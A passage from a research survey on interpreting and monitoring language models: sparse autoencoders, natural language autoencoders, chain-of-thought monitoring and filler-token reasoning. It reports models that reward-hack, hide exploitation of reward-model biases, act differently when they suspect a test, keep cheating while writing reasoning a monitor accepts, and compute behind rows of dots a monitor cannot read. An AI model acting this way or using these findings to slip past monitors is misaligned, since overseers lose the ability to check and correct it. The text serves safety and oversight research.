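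Text-based labeling also has trouble with features that fire very often or never. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) notes that many SAEs have features that fire on 10% to 50% of all tokens, and it is hard to say what so many tokens have in common. "Dead" features never fire on the researchers' texts, so they get no text-based label. They made up as much as 29% of the features in some of the Gemma SAEs that Gur-Arieh and colleagues examined. Using prompts built from the output-based labels and tokens, the researchers activated 62% of a sample of dead features in the residual stream, but only 9% in the feed-forward blocks. Most responded to a single token placed after the marker that begins a text, so many may do nothing important. But a feature that fires only on a backdoor's secret trigger would also appear dead.

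### What the autoencoder leaves out

Feature labels don't cover h − ĥ, the part of a state that the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) calls this error "dark matter". This error is unrelated to the dark space, which depends on W_U.

Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the original state could predict more than 90% of the variation in the length of an SAE's error vector, but only about half of the vector itself. How much an SAE will miss at a given token is therefore much easier to predict than what it will miss. The half that a linear function cannot predict may be a different kind of content, which would be a problem for a method that describes states as sums of directions. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones, so making SAEs larger may not be enough. Using the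 output of SAEs at earlier layers reduced the unpredictable part somewhat.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite later work showing that a feature can silently fail to fire on some of the cases its label covers, and that SAEs of different sizes do not yield one basic set of features. An inactive "deception" feature is therefore weak evidence that the model's state contains nothing about deception.

### Good labels from random models

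A high label score doesn't establish that the model learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomized weights. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing.

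In many settings, labels from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

A possible explanation is that a random network still gives the same token the same starting vector every time, and the later layers don't completely scramble it. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that fires on the word "bank", and the label "the word bank" will predict its activations correctly even though the model cannot use the word. Consistent with this, the random models' features tended to fire on only one or a few tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect if they represent more abstract ideas.

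The labels of the random models' features correctly describe when the features fire. The result only undermines concluding from good label scores that the model's computation has been explained. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing SAEs with ones trained on random models, and measuring how abstract the features are.

### Do features outside the vocabulary matter for safety?

At most about 15% of the features in one Claude model lined up with the J-space, the set of states that can be built from a few Jacobian-lens vectors. To measure this, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* scored every feature's direction with the lens and checked how sharply the scores peaked on a few tokens. One feature with a very sharp peak has the top tokens "limits", "Limit" and "lím", and fires on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model is not about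 to write "limit". Features with flat scores include one for the loop variable in code that counts down and one for section headings in academic papers. Their top tokens are unrelated to their apparent meanings.

People can still describe these flat-scoring features, because the features also have text-based labels. So although the remaining 85% or so cannot be named from one vocabulary readout, many of them can be put into words. An overseer with both the lens and the labels can recognize considerably more than one with only the lens.

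If the unaligned features are mostly syntax and bookkeeping, it seems reasonable for an overseer to pay less attention to them. A feature for section headings is unlikely to reveal a plan to deceive. The next feed-forward block also amplifies the most aligned features strongly and the least aligned half only about as weakly as random directions.

But the conclusion that these features are harmless relies on their apparent meaning, which researchers judge largely from the passages that activate them. The output tests showed that labels based on such passages can be poor guides to a feature's effects. A feature that fires on section headings might also direct attention to instructions under a particular heading, and its label would not show this effect. Features that do bookkeeping can also control behavior. Claude, for example, uses a count of characters to decide where to break lines.

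The ability to name more features has also not yet clearly improved auditing. In the test where automated auditors judged eighteen claims about Claude Opus 4.6's thinking, the researchers gave one auditor SAE features instead of Jacobian-lens readings. The auditor with the lens did modestly better on four claims and worse on one. The correct answers came from a study that used an activation verbalizer, so neither auditor could get credit for noticing something the verbalizer had missed.

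## Translating activations into sentences

Activation verbalizers describe another model's internal vectors in sentences, so they can express relations that a list of tokens or feature labels leaves out. But a verbalizer is also a language model that has learned much about the world and about what texts usually contain, so it can write a plausible description while using very little information from the vector.

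### Putting a vector where a word would go

Researchers can overwrite the vector at any token position while a model runs. Two methods from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, use this to get descriptions of a vector without any training. They copy the vector at the last token of one text into a run on a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and let the model continue the prompt. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, note that the output can depend heavily on the choice of prompt.

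Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about the vectors they receive. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes four of them, including one for Llama-3.3-70B and one for Claude Haiku 3.5. Training used about a million examples and took only 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard examples include classification tasks, questions about conversations, and predicting the tokens before or after a stretch of activations.

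An overseer can ask an oracle about the specific property that matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives an oracle a model's state and asks whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. It presents the options in both orders, in case the oracle is biased toward the last one, and compares the scores of the two answers. In one version the oracle can only answer with one of those two words, so it will report a belief even if the state contains none. Oracles are also limited by their training, which requires examples whose answers researchers already know.

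### Rebuilding the vector from its description

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic for three Claude models. An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a vector h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of four or five short passages. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one h came from, reads the description and produces a vector ĥ. It sees neither h nor the original text. Training minimizes the distance between the two vectors, after scaling h to length one:

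loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because its output is a choice of words, which training cannot adjust by tiny amounts. Training makes the verbalizer's descriptions more likely when they lead to better reconstructions.

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be in English, and in some early runs they became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be processing at the end of each passage, and first trained both models on the resulting summaries. They also penalized the verbalizer for drifting from its initial way of writing. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, objects that the descriptions therefore partly reflect Opus's idea of how a model's thoughts should sound. Fraser-Taliente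 and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

The reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the descriptions, rather than on a private code between the two models that happens to look like English. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse.

### What the unreconstructed part contains

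The standard score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average state:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The Claude NLAs scored about 0.3–0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6–0.8 at the end of training.

The share of the state that words cannot express may be smaller than the missing 20–40%. Each description has fewer than 500 tokens, and the score kept rising with more training, so a longer description or a better pair of models might capture some of the remainder.

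The reconstructed part also includes content that the words don't express. The reconstructor is made from the target model, so if a description quotes the text, the reconstructor can recompute much of the original state, including parts that nobody could describe. For example, it might recreate the model's character count from a quoted line of verse, even if the description doesn't mention a number. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) measured how much can be recovered this way in Qwen3-8B. A reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA whose descriptions often quoted the text.

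The amount of wordless content could therefore be larger or smaller than the remainder. A higher reconstruction score also doesn't guarantee more useful descriptions. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed states less well than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of whether descriptions contain known information.

### What sentences add to a list of words

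An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Well before the reply began, the NLA's descriptions contained the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, which paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. A vocabulary readout might have shown "Russian", but not that the model was attributing the language to the user.

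Researchers can also test relations by editing a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's state at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than after a random change. Neither word names a number, so the edit did more than make the model likelier to output the new word.

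Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the state affects the choice, but point out that the state could represent the instructions rather than a belief about them. The behavior was also fragile and did not appear when the researchers used the public version of the model.

A more limited way to get beyond single tokens is to score individual phrases against an internal state, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) does. These scores can't express how concepts relate, but they are easier to check because researchers can keep the candidate phrases fixed, swap the state and see whether the ranking changes.

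An NLA might also read quantities that a model stores on a curve, because the verbalizer can compute nonlinear functions of the vector. But at best it would report a value, not the shape of the curve or the algorithm that uses it.

### Measuring unspoken suspicion of a test

A model that suspects it is in a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for suspicions that Opus 4.6 did not express. They picked 50 random tokens from its responses in each transcript and generated a description at each one. A grader model then checked the descriptions for direct references to a test, and one was enough to flag the transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

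The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of sixteen evaluations. On seven of those ten, Opus never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the rate as 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The rate was under 1% on claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for training. The method flagged two of 50 coding sessions inside Anthropic, both about designing evaluations.

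The differences between these rates are more informative than the rates themselves. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, checking 50 descriptions per transcript would falsely flag about 5% of transcripts. The researchers warn against taking a rate of 20% to mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

They also tried to change the suspicion directly. Adding a vector that represents being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the rate. In another experiment, they made prompts more realistic, for example by turning an exam question about a chemical compound into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance.

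Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing an artificial prompt or a benchmark's formatting would respond to these changes in the same way. The design partly addresses this objection, because the grader was built to ignore descriptions that merely mention an exam format, and the added vector came from prompts stating outright that the model was being tested. Still, the results are stronger evidence that Claude's states distinguish tests from ordinary use than that Claude believes it is being tested. They also don't show that the suspicion changes behavior. The Jacobian-lens audit of the blackmail scenario is more direct evidence that it does.

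The method also misses suspicions. In Opus 4.6's blackmail test, the model voiced suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. But the descriptions did not mention suspicion even right next to where the model voiced it.

### Finding a hidden motive

The researchers also tested whether NLAs help an automated auditor. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it discovered that the target knew it was exploiting documented biases.

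According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA's descriptions then labeled this as a known reward-model bias. Auditors who could search the data containing the invented study did well by searching alone, and the NLA did not improve their results further.

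This is a real improvement in a difficult setting, but the setup helped the NLA in two ways. First, the researchers read a layer near the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but never the idea connecting them. Second, the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had also learned about the Oxford study. It could in principle have detected only the chocolate in the activation and filled in the rest from its training. In that case, an auditor would still have found the right answer, but the description would be weaker evidence of what the target model was computing at that token.

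### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat throughout training. Broad themes were right more often than details. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that wasn't in the passage. Claims that recurred at neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore recommend reading descriptions for repeated themes and confirming them by other methods.

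*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) showed that reconstruction only weakly favors true descriptions. Using an NLA for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Denamganaï had the reconstructor turn competing descriptions into vectors and checked which vector was closer to the real state. The correct description was closer than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it was closer than copies of itself with one false claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", only 60.2% of the time, which with 35 conversations is compatible with the 50% expected by chance. On average, a single false claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

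The test assumes the original description is true and covers only claims about the conversation, which a person could check against the transcript. Claims about what the model is doing are harder to check. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description with two claims, that a state responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to locate the vector. If so, replacing the second with a false account of the state's purpose would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction. They add that the advice to confirm findings by other methods works worst for hidden goals, which usually can't be checked independently.

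Training can reduce the errors. Bazzani and Mossing had a judge model reward true claims and penalize false ones for the last 50 rounds of training, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. More training on reconstruction alone did not reliably help. After the first 100 rounds, descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for a math problem, even though reconstruction kept improving.

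### Whether descriptions add anything to the text

A verbalizer can answer correctly by working out what the input text was. Li and colleagues tested this with questions such as which currency a country uses. Llama-3.1-8B was right 64% of the time when given only the text and the question. A decoder trained to answer questions about the model's activations also scored 64%, and Patchscopes scored 38%.

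To separate the verbalizer's knowledge from the target model's, the researchers then taught a verbalizer facts about invented people that the target had never seen. A faithful description of the target's states would contain none of these facts, yet the verbalizer gave the invented answers 12–45% of the time, depending on the question. Some were probably lucky guesses from short lists of possible answers, but the verbalizer was clearly drawing on its own knowledge. The experiments demonstrate this risk, but they don't measure it for NLAs, a newer method that is trained differently and was not tested.

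Oracles have had similar trouble. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle that read the tokens just before a model's answer scored 0.55 at predicting whether the answer would be A or B, where 0.5 is chance. On arithmetic problems it made up numbers. But it predicted neighboring tokens in a model's reasoning better than a language model that saw the same tokens, so it was getting some information from the activations. The post attributes the problems to current training data and methods, and remains optimistic about the approach.

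*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test so far. Three of its four authors also worked on the original NLA paper. The researchers collected surprising behaviors from ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the parameters were renamed to a and b. Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict which edits would change a behavior. It did no better with an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder than with the transcript alone.

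The descriptions usually mentioned both the behavior and the relevant part of the prompt, but explicitly connected them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools did well in earlier audits because an implanted quirk shows up as something absent from the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behavior is usually in the prompt already. They leave open whether activations lack the causal connection or current tools fail to extract it. They also found that Opus could guess the causes in four of the original NLA case studies, including the Russian replies, from a description of the behavior alone.

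Bazzani and Mossing found a case where descriptions do add something. They had Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language, using either the text or NLA descriptions of its own internal states as it read the text. It did better with the descriptions for nearly all of the 32 wordings of each question. Qwen probably uses these properties to predict words but can't report them when asked. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the descriptions would have added little here for an overseer with access to a stronger model.

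### When a state has no words

A verbalizer has no natural way to indicate that it found nothing it could put into words. The NLA's prompt asks for an explanation of every vector, so in such cases the verbalizer can only describe something else. This happened in the blackmail test even with a thought that the model had just expressed in words.

Descriptions can also be vague, but this happened mainly when training encouraged it. Bazzani and Mossing penalized false claims throughout training instead of only at the end, and the resulting NLA made fewer errors largely by being less specific. When a passage described a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA wrongly connected it with Berkeley and Loyola, while the new one described an academic event in a "likely university setting".

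Fluent error is the best-documented of the three outcomes. But the universities, chronicles and numbers in these errors all have names, so the tests show how verbalizers fail on content that words can express. None of the tests involved planting a state known to have no verbal equivalent and checking how the verbalizer described it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model could respond to a backdoor's trigger without being able to describe it, and they don't know whether an NLA would detect this. Poor reconstruction at the trigger might serve as a warning, unless the description quoted enough of the surrounding text for the reconstructor to rebuild the state.

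## Monitoring the written chain of thought

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought (CoT) before they act or answer, and a CoT monitor checks this text instead of the model's vectors. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the monitor as an automated system that reads the CoT and other relevant information and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or investigate further. The monitor is typically another frontier model, which reviews the agent's actions as well as its reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

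Models are often surprisingly open in their chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues cite phrases such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". They attribute this openness to how developers train the models. Developers train a model's answers to look helpful and harmless, but the reinforcement learning that teaches it to reason usually rewards only the final result. The chain of thought can therefore contain things that training would penalize in an answer.

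### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

A CoT monitor relies on a limit of the transformer design, so unlike a lens, it doesn't need middle layers that can be turned into tokens. Information moves up through the layers, and attention carries it to later positions. It can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only if the model outputs a token, which then becomes part of the next input.

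A model with 60 layers can perform at most 60 steps in a row, one per layer, before it has to write a token. A chain of 200 steps takes at least four passes through the layers, with at least three written tokens between them. Each token also carries limited information. If the vocabulary has 129,000 tokens, one token carries at most 17 bits, while the internal state that produced it may contain thousands of numbers. A model has to write a lot of text if its early layers need many results from its late layers.

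Korbak and colleagues argue that on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default people can understand what it writes there. They call this the externalized reasoning property. The first claim follows from the architecture. The second is an observation about current models, which learn from human text and so tend to use words the way people do. A model could in principle give its words private meanings, and they cite earlier research in which models drifted away from legible English when training rewarded only outcomes.

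Even if both halves hold, the text may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. Suppose an agent has to write out a long plan for moving a database, and does so honestly. It could still decide, within a single forward pass, to leave the password in a public file, and that decision would not have to appear in the text.

### Having to write it down and tending to

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a chain of thought might reveal misbehavior. Either the model cannot do the task without writing out its reasoning (necessity), or it can but usually writes it out anyway (propensity). A monitor that relies on propensity can still catch a lot of misbehavior, but a model that learns it is being monitored might stop writing the revealing parts.

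Most measurements of what CoTs leave out concern models' propensity to omit it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints into prompts and checked whether reasoning models that used a hint said so. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), disclosure rates were often below 20%, though much higher in some settings. The paper also cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found models justifying their answers after the fact on ordinary comparison questions with no planted hints.

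These numbers, which look bad for CoT monitoring, come from tests where a hint gives away the answer. A model needs almost no reasoning to use such a hint, so it has no need to write about it. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues studied tasks that require a CoT. According to Brauer and colleagues, Emmons's team argues that models struggle to evade a monitor on such tasks without significant help. Dhoot reports the same effect in eleven models in *Where does hint following and concealment arise*. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but they wrote out their work when using a hint required real computation.

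The two sets of results are compatible, and how reassuring they are depends on which kind of task the dangerous behavior resembles. A model probably has to plan to steal its own weights unnoticed, but it can flatter a user or quietly favor one job applicant without planning. Korbak and colleagues call it an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, and they expect this to become less likely as people give AI systems more high-stakes tasks. For example, an agent that already has permission to delete backups can do so without a plan.

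### How researchers measure it

OpenAI's researchers define monitorability as how well an overseer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it similarly and explicitly includes evidence other than the CoT. Monitorability is a more modest goal than faithfulness, which requires the text to reflect how the model reached its answer. A CoT could leave out most of the computation and still reliably reveal cheating.

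Korbak and colleagues suggest several ways to test how well a chain of thought (CoT) can be monitored. One can have another model rate how clear the CoT is, change the CoT and see whether the answer changes, measure what the model can do without a CoT, or run a monitor and count how much misbehavior it catches. The last is the most direct. It needs a score that a useless monitor can't do well on, because if one run in a hundred involves cheating, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time.

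In April 2026, OpenAI released code for such a score, along with most of its test datasets, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. The score is g-mean², the square of a standard measure for lopsided data:

g-mean² = (share of bad runs flagged) × (share of good runs passed)

A monitor that flags 80% of the bad runs and passes 90% of the good ones scores 0.72, while a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. The release also includes a filter for tests that change something in the prompt and check whether the monitor detects the change's effect on the model. A model's answers vary from run to run even when the prompt stays the same, and the filter makes the estimates less sensitive to cases where this noise dominates.

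A low score may be the monitor's fault rather than the model's. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, separate the two using mutual information, which measures how much knowing the CoT, C, reduces uncertainty about the output, Y:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose a model cheats on half of its coding tasks. If Y is whether it cheated, H(Y) is 1 bit. If the model's CoTs look the same either way, the mutual information between the CoT and Y is zero, and no monitor can do better than chance by reading them. But suppose the CoTs differ only in their first word, which is "Right" when the model is going to cheat and "OK" when it isn't. The mutual information is now a full bit, but a monitor that doesn't know the code still can't tell when the model is cheating. Anwar and colleagues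 show that nonzero mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. The "information gap" is their term for the difference between the information in the text and what the monitor can extract.

Developers publish few of these measurements in a comparable form. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks them to publish four indicators: how natural the CoT is, how faithful it is, how much misbehavior monitors detect, and how much the CoT adds to monitoring. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none covers all four.

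### Training that touches the text

How open a model is in its chain of thought (CoT) depends on developers not rewarding or punishing what it writes there. If a model loses reward whenever it writes "Let's hack", it can learn to stop hacking or to stop writing about it. Brauer and colleagues cite an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a model trained strongly against a CoT monitor kept cheating but wrote reasoning that the monitor accepted.

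Developers have graded the CoT by accident. OpenAI disclosed that in some training runs, for models up to GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini, the graders that help set the reward could see the CoT. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The safety organization Redwood Research mostly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, and noted that Anthropic had made the same mistake with models including Claude Opus 4.6. Korbak and colleagues also warn of a subtler pressure, in which training the answer to look good may make the CoT look good too, because the same weights produce both.

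Training might also restore lost monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a stage that rewards CoTs for being informative about the model's own output, again in the sense of mutual information. The stage uses no labels or monitor, so the model isn't learning to fool a monitor. It improved monitorability in all three models they tried. One had become less monitorable through compressed reasoning, one through training against a monitor and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents.

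This is encouraging, but the objective alone would reward the "Right" and "OK" code equally. The results suggest that training produced readable text in these cases, perhaps because the models already had a strong habit of writing that way. It is unclear whether training would do the same in a model with a reason to hide something.

### OpenAI's study of the whole training process

A developer may lose the ability to monitor a model's CoT even if it never trains the CoT directly. In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which examines pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data. They track no-CoT capability, which is how hard a task the model can solve without writing out its reasoning, and CoT controllability, which is how much the model can control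 what its CoT looks like.

The first bears on necessity, because if a model can solve a task without writing out its reasoning, the text no longer has to reveal anything. The second bears more on propensity and on whether the text means what it seems to mean. A model with good control over its CoT could leave out the incriminating step or replace it with something bland.

| Part of the training process | What it can increase |
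|---|---|
| Lower perplexity in the base model | No-CoT capability |
| Some changes of architecture | No-CoT capability |
| Reinforcement learning | CoT controllability |
| Model-generated data | CoT controllability |

Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their CoTs as developers scale toward more intelligent systems. They also call both quantities imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that could multiply two numbers without writing out the steps may write them out anyway, and a model that can disguise its reasoning when told to may never do so unprompted. The proxies measure what a model could hide, so they can get worse for a while without monitors catching any less.

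The result about perplexity is probably the most awkward for developers, because the goal of pretraining is to reduce perplexity, the model's uncertainty about the next token. In December 2026, the pseudonymous blogger draganover, in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with the no-CoT capability of models fine-tuned from it. One plausible explanation is that much human text skips steps. To predict the answer that directly follows a math problem in a textbook, a model has to work it out before writing anything, and models that predict text better are better at doing so.

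A correlation across models cannot establish this explanation, since models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer. But the trend gives overseers reason to worry whatever its cause. draganover wants all frontier developers to publish how their models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, which are the lengths of the tasks, measured in human working time, that the models can do without written reasoning. OpenAI has already published this relationship, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have released perplexity scores.

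Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found a similar trend in tests outside the companies. They report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening in the frontier models AISI tests before release, some faster than AISI had expected. Constantin reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that safety researchers say OpenAI's Astra, whose architecture the next section discusses, reasons less in visible text.

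### A ceiling on silent planning

There is also evidence that silent reasoning remains shallow, at least when the model hasn't been taught the method. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tests models on a puzzle with an adjustable number of steps. Several branches of equal length lead away from a starting node. The model sees a shuffled list of connections and the end node of one branch, and must name the first node on that branch.

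If a branch runs from the start through A and B to C, and C is the target, the model has to find that B leads to C, then that A leads to B, and answer "A". Nothing near the start distinguishes the branches, so there is no shortcut. Xu and colleagues define the depth as the number of nodes on the branch, which is three here. They trained each model on a single depth and gave it feedback only on the final answer, so it couldn't learn short branches first and build up from there. A model passed a depth if it beat guessing by any detectable margin for at least one number of branches.

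A tiny eight-layer transformer trained from scratch reached depth three, and adding layers or attention heads didn't get it to four. Fine-tuned Qwen models and GPT-4o reached four or five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could only prompt with examples, reached seven with its reasoning turned off. When trained to write out the steps instead, models solved depth twenty, the greatest depth tried, after only 20 training updates.

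The models seem to be limited mostly by their ability to discover the method. Models trained directly on depths six, seven or eight never did better than guessing, yet models trained on depth five could handle problems up to depth eight. When they failed at greater depths, they mostly named a node on the correct branch but had traced the branch back only part of the way. In earlier research by Saparov and colleagues, small transformers trained on easy and hard problems together learned to plan at least 15 steps in one forward pass.

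This supports the argument from necessity in one important case. A model that needs to come up with a new ten-step scheme will probably have to write some of it down. The support is weaker for anything the model has practiced, because real training data contains easy and hard versions of the same problem, much like the mixture that made deeper planning possible. Xu and colleagues say that their results don't rule out deeper silent planning. The results are also consistent with OpenAI's, because going from three steps to seven increases no-CoT capability but is still far short of twenty.

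### Reasoning over rows of dots

A model can also write tokens that have nothing to do with what it is computing. Brauer and colleagues put meaningless filler, such as a row of dots or the numbers 1 to 50, between a question and the space for its answer. They used four kinds of question:

- adding a number to a recalled fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93
- adding two recalled facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon
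- finding a letter in an unstated name, such as the last letter of the capital of Haryana
- solving a short chain of equations with invented variable names

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues found that filler didn't help the language models of the time, but it does help some recent ones. On the equations, filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, from 31% to 61%, and that of Kimi K2, another open model, from 18% to 36%. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences worked less well. The filler had to come after the question to help. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition.

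Neither DeepSeek V3 nor Kimi K2 had gone through reinforcement learning for reasoning. Kimi K2.5 had, and it also improved on the equations, from 31% to 46%, with its normal reasoning suppressed. When the researchers told it not to reason in words and showed it examples, it wrote the filler itself in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with 25 dots and to 46% with 25 counting tokens, but a monitor reading its chain of thought would see only the dots or counting tokens.

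Brauer and colleagues then examined what DeepSeek V3 computes at the dots. Without filler, up to 16% of the attention from the answer position goes to the question. With filler, this drops to 3–4%, and much of the attention goes to the dots, which attend to the question. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to its middle layers, shows the first fact at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appears in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, the lens usually still showed both facts but not the sum, so the model had recalled the facts correctly but failed to add them.

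To check that the answer depends on this content, they took two questions that differed only in the recalled fact and copied the stored attention data at the dots from one run into the other. The answer to the question the data came from rose from about 96th place in the model's ranking to about 11th, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. For the equations, the corresponding answer rose from 236th place to 15th, and the model gave it 6% of the time. The model therefore uses information carried at the dots, but it can evidently get some of what it needs from elsewhere.

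### Reading the hidden values

Hidden states are much easier to read when you know what to look for, and a real auditor wouldn't know. Brauer and colleagues therefore built a procedure that uses only the hidden states. It applies the logit lens at every dot in the second half of the layers, subtracts each token's average score over many questions to remove words that always score high, and adds up the remaining scores. A language model then receives the top 50 tokens, without the question or the answer, and guesses what the hidden states represented.

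| Task and model | Correct without filler | Correct with filler | Hidden values are the top two tokens | Hidden values are in the judge's top two guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% | 85% | 94% |
| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% | 35% | 82% |
| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% | 74% | 90% |
| Letter, DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% | 67% | 93% |
| Letter, Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% | 62% | 90% |
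| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% | 82% | 83% |

For tasks with one hidden value, the fourth column counts cases where that value was among the top two tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge for the last column. Brauer and colleagues scored only questions the model had answered correctly, since these have a clear hidden value to find.

The judge, Sonnet, might simply be good at guessing, so two tests changed the lists it was given to see what it relied on. Removing everything except numbers from the lists for DeepSeek's two-fact questions cut Sonnet's success from 82% to 36%, about what the list gives without a judge. Keeping the words but replacing the two correct numbers with random ones cut it to 39%. Sonnet apparently uses words such as the names of elements to decide which of the listed numbers matter. The judge added almost nothing on the equations, which have no such context.

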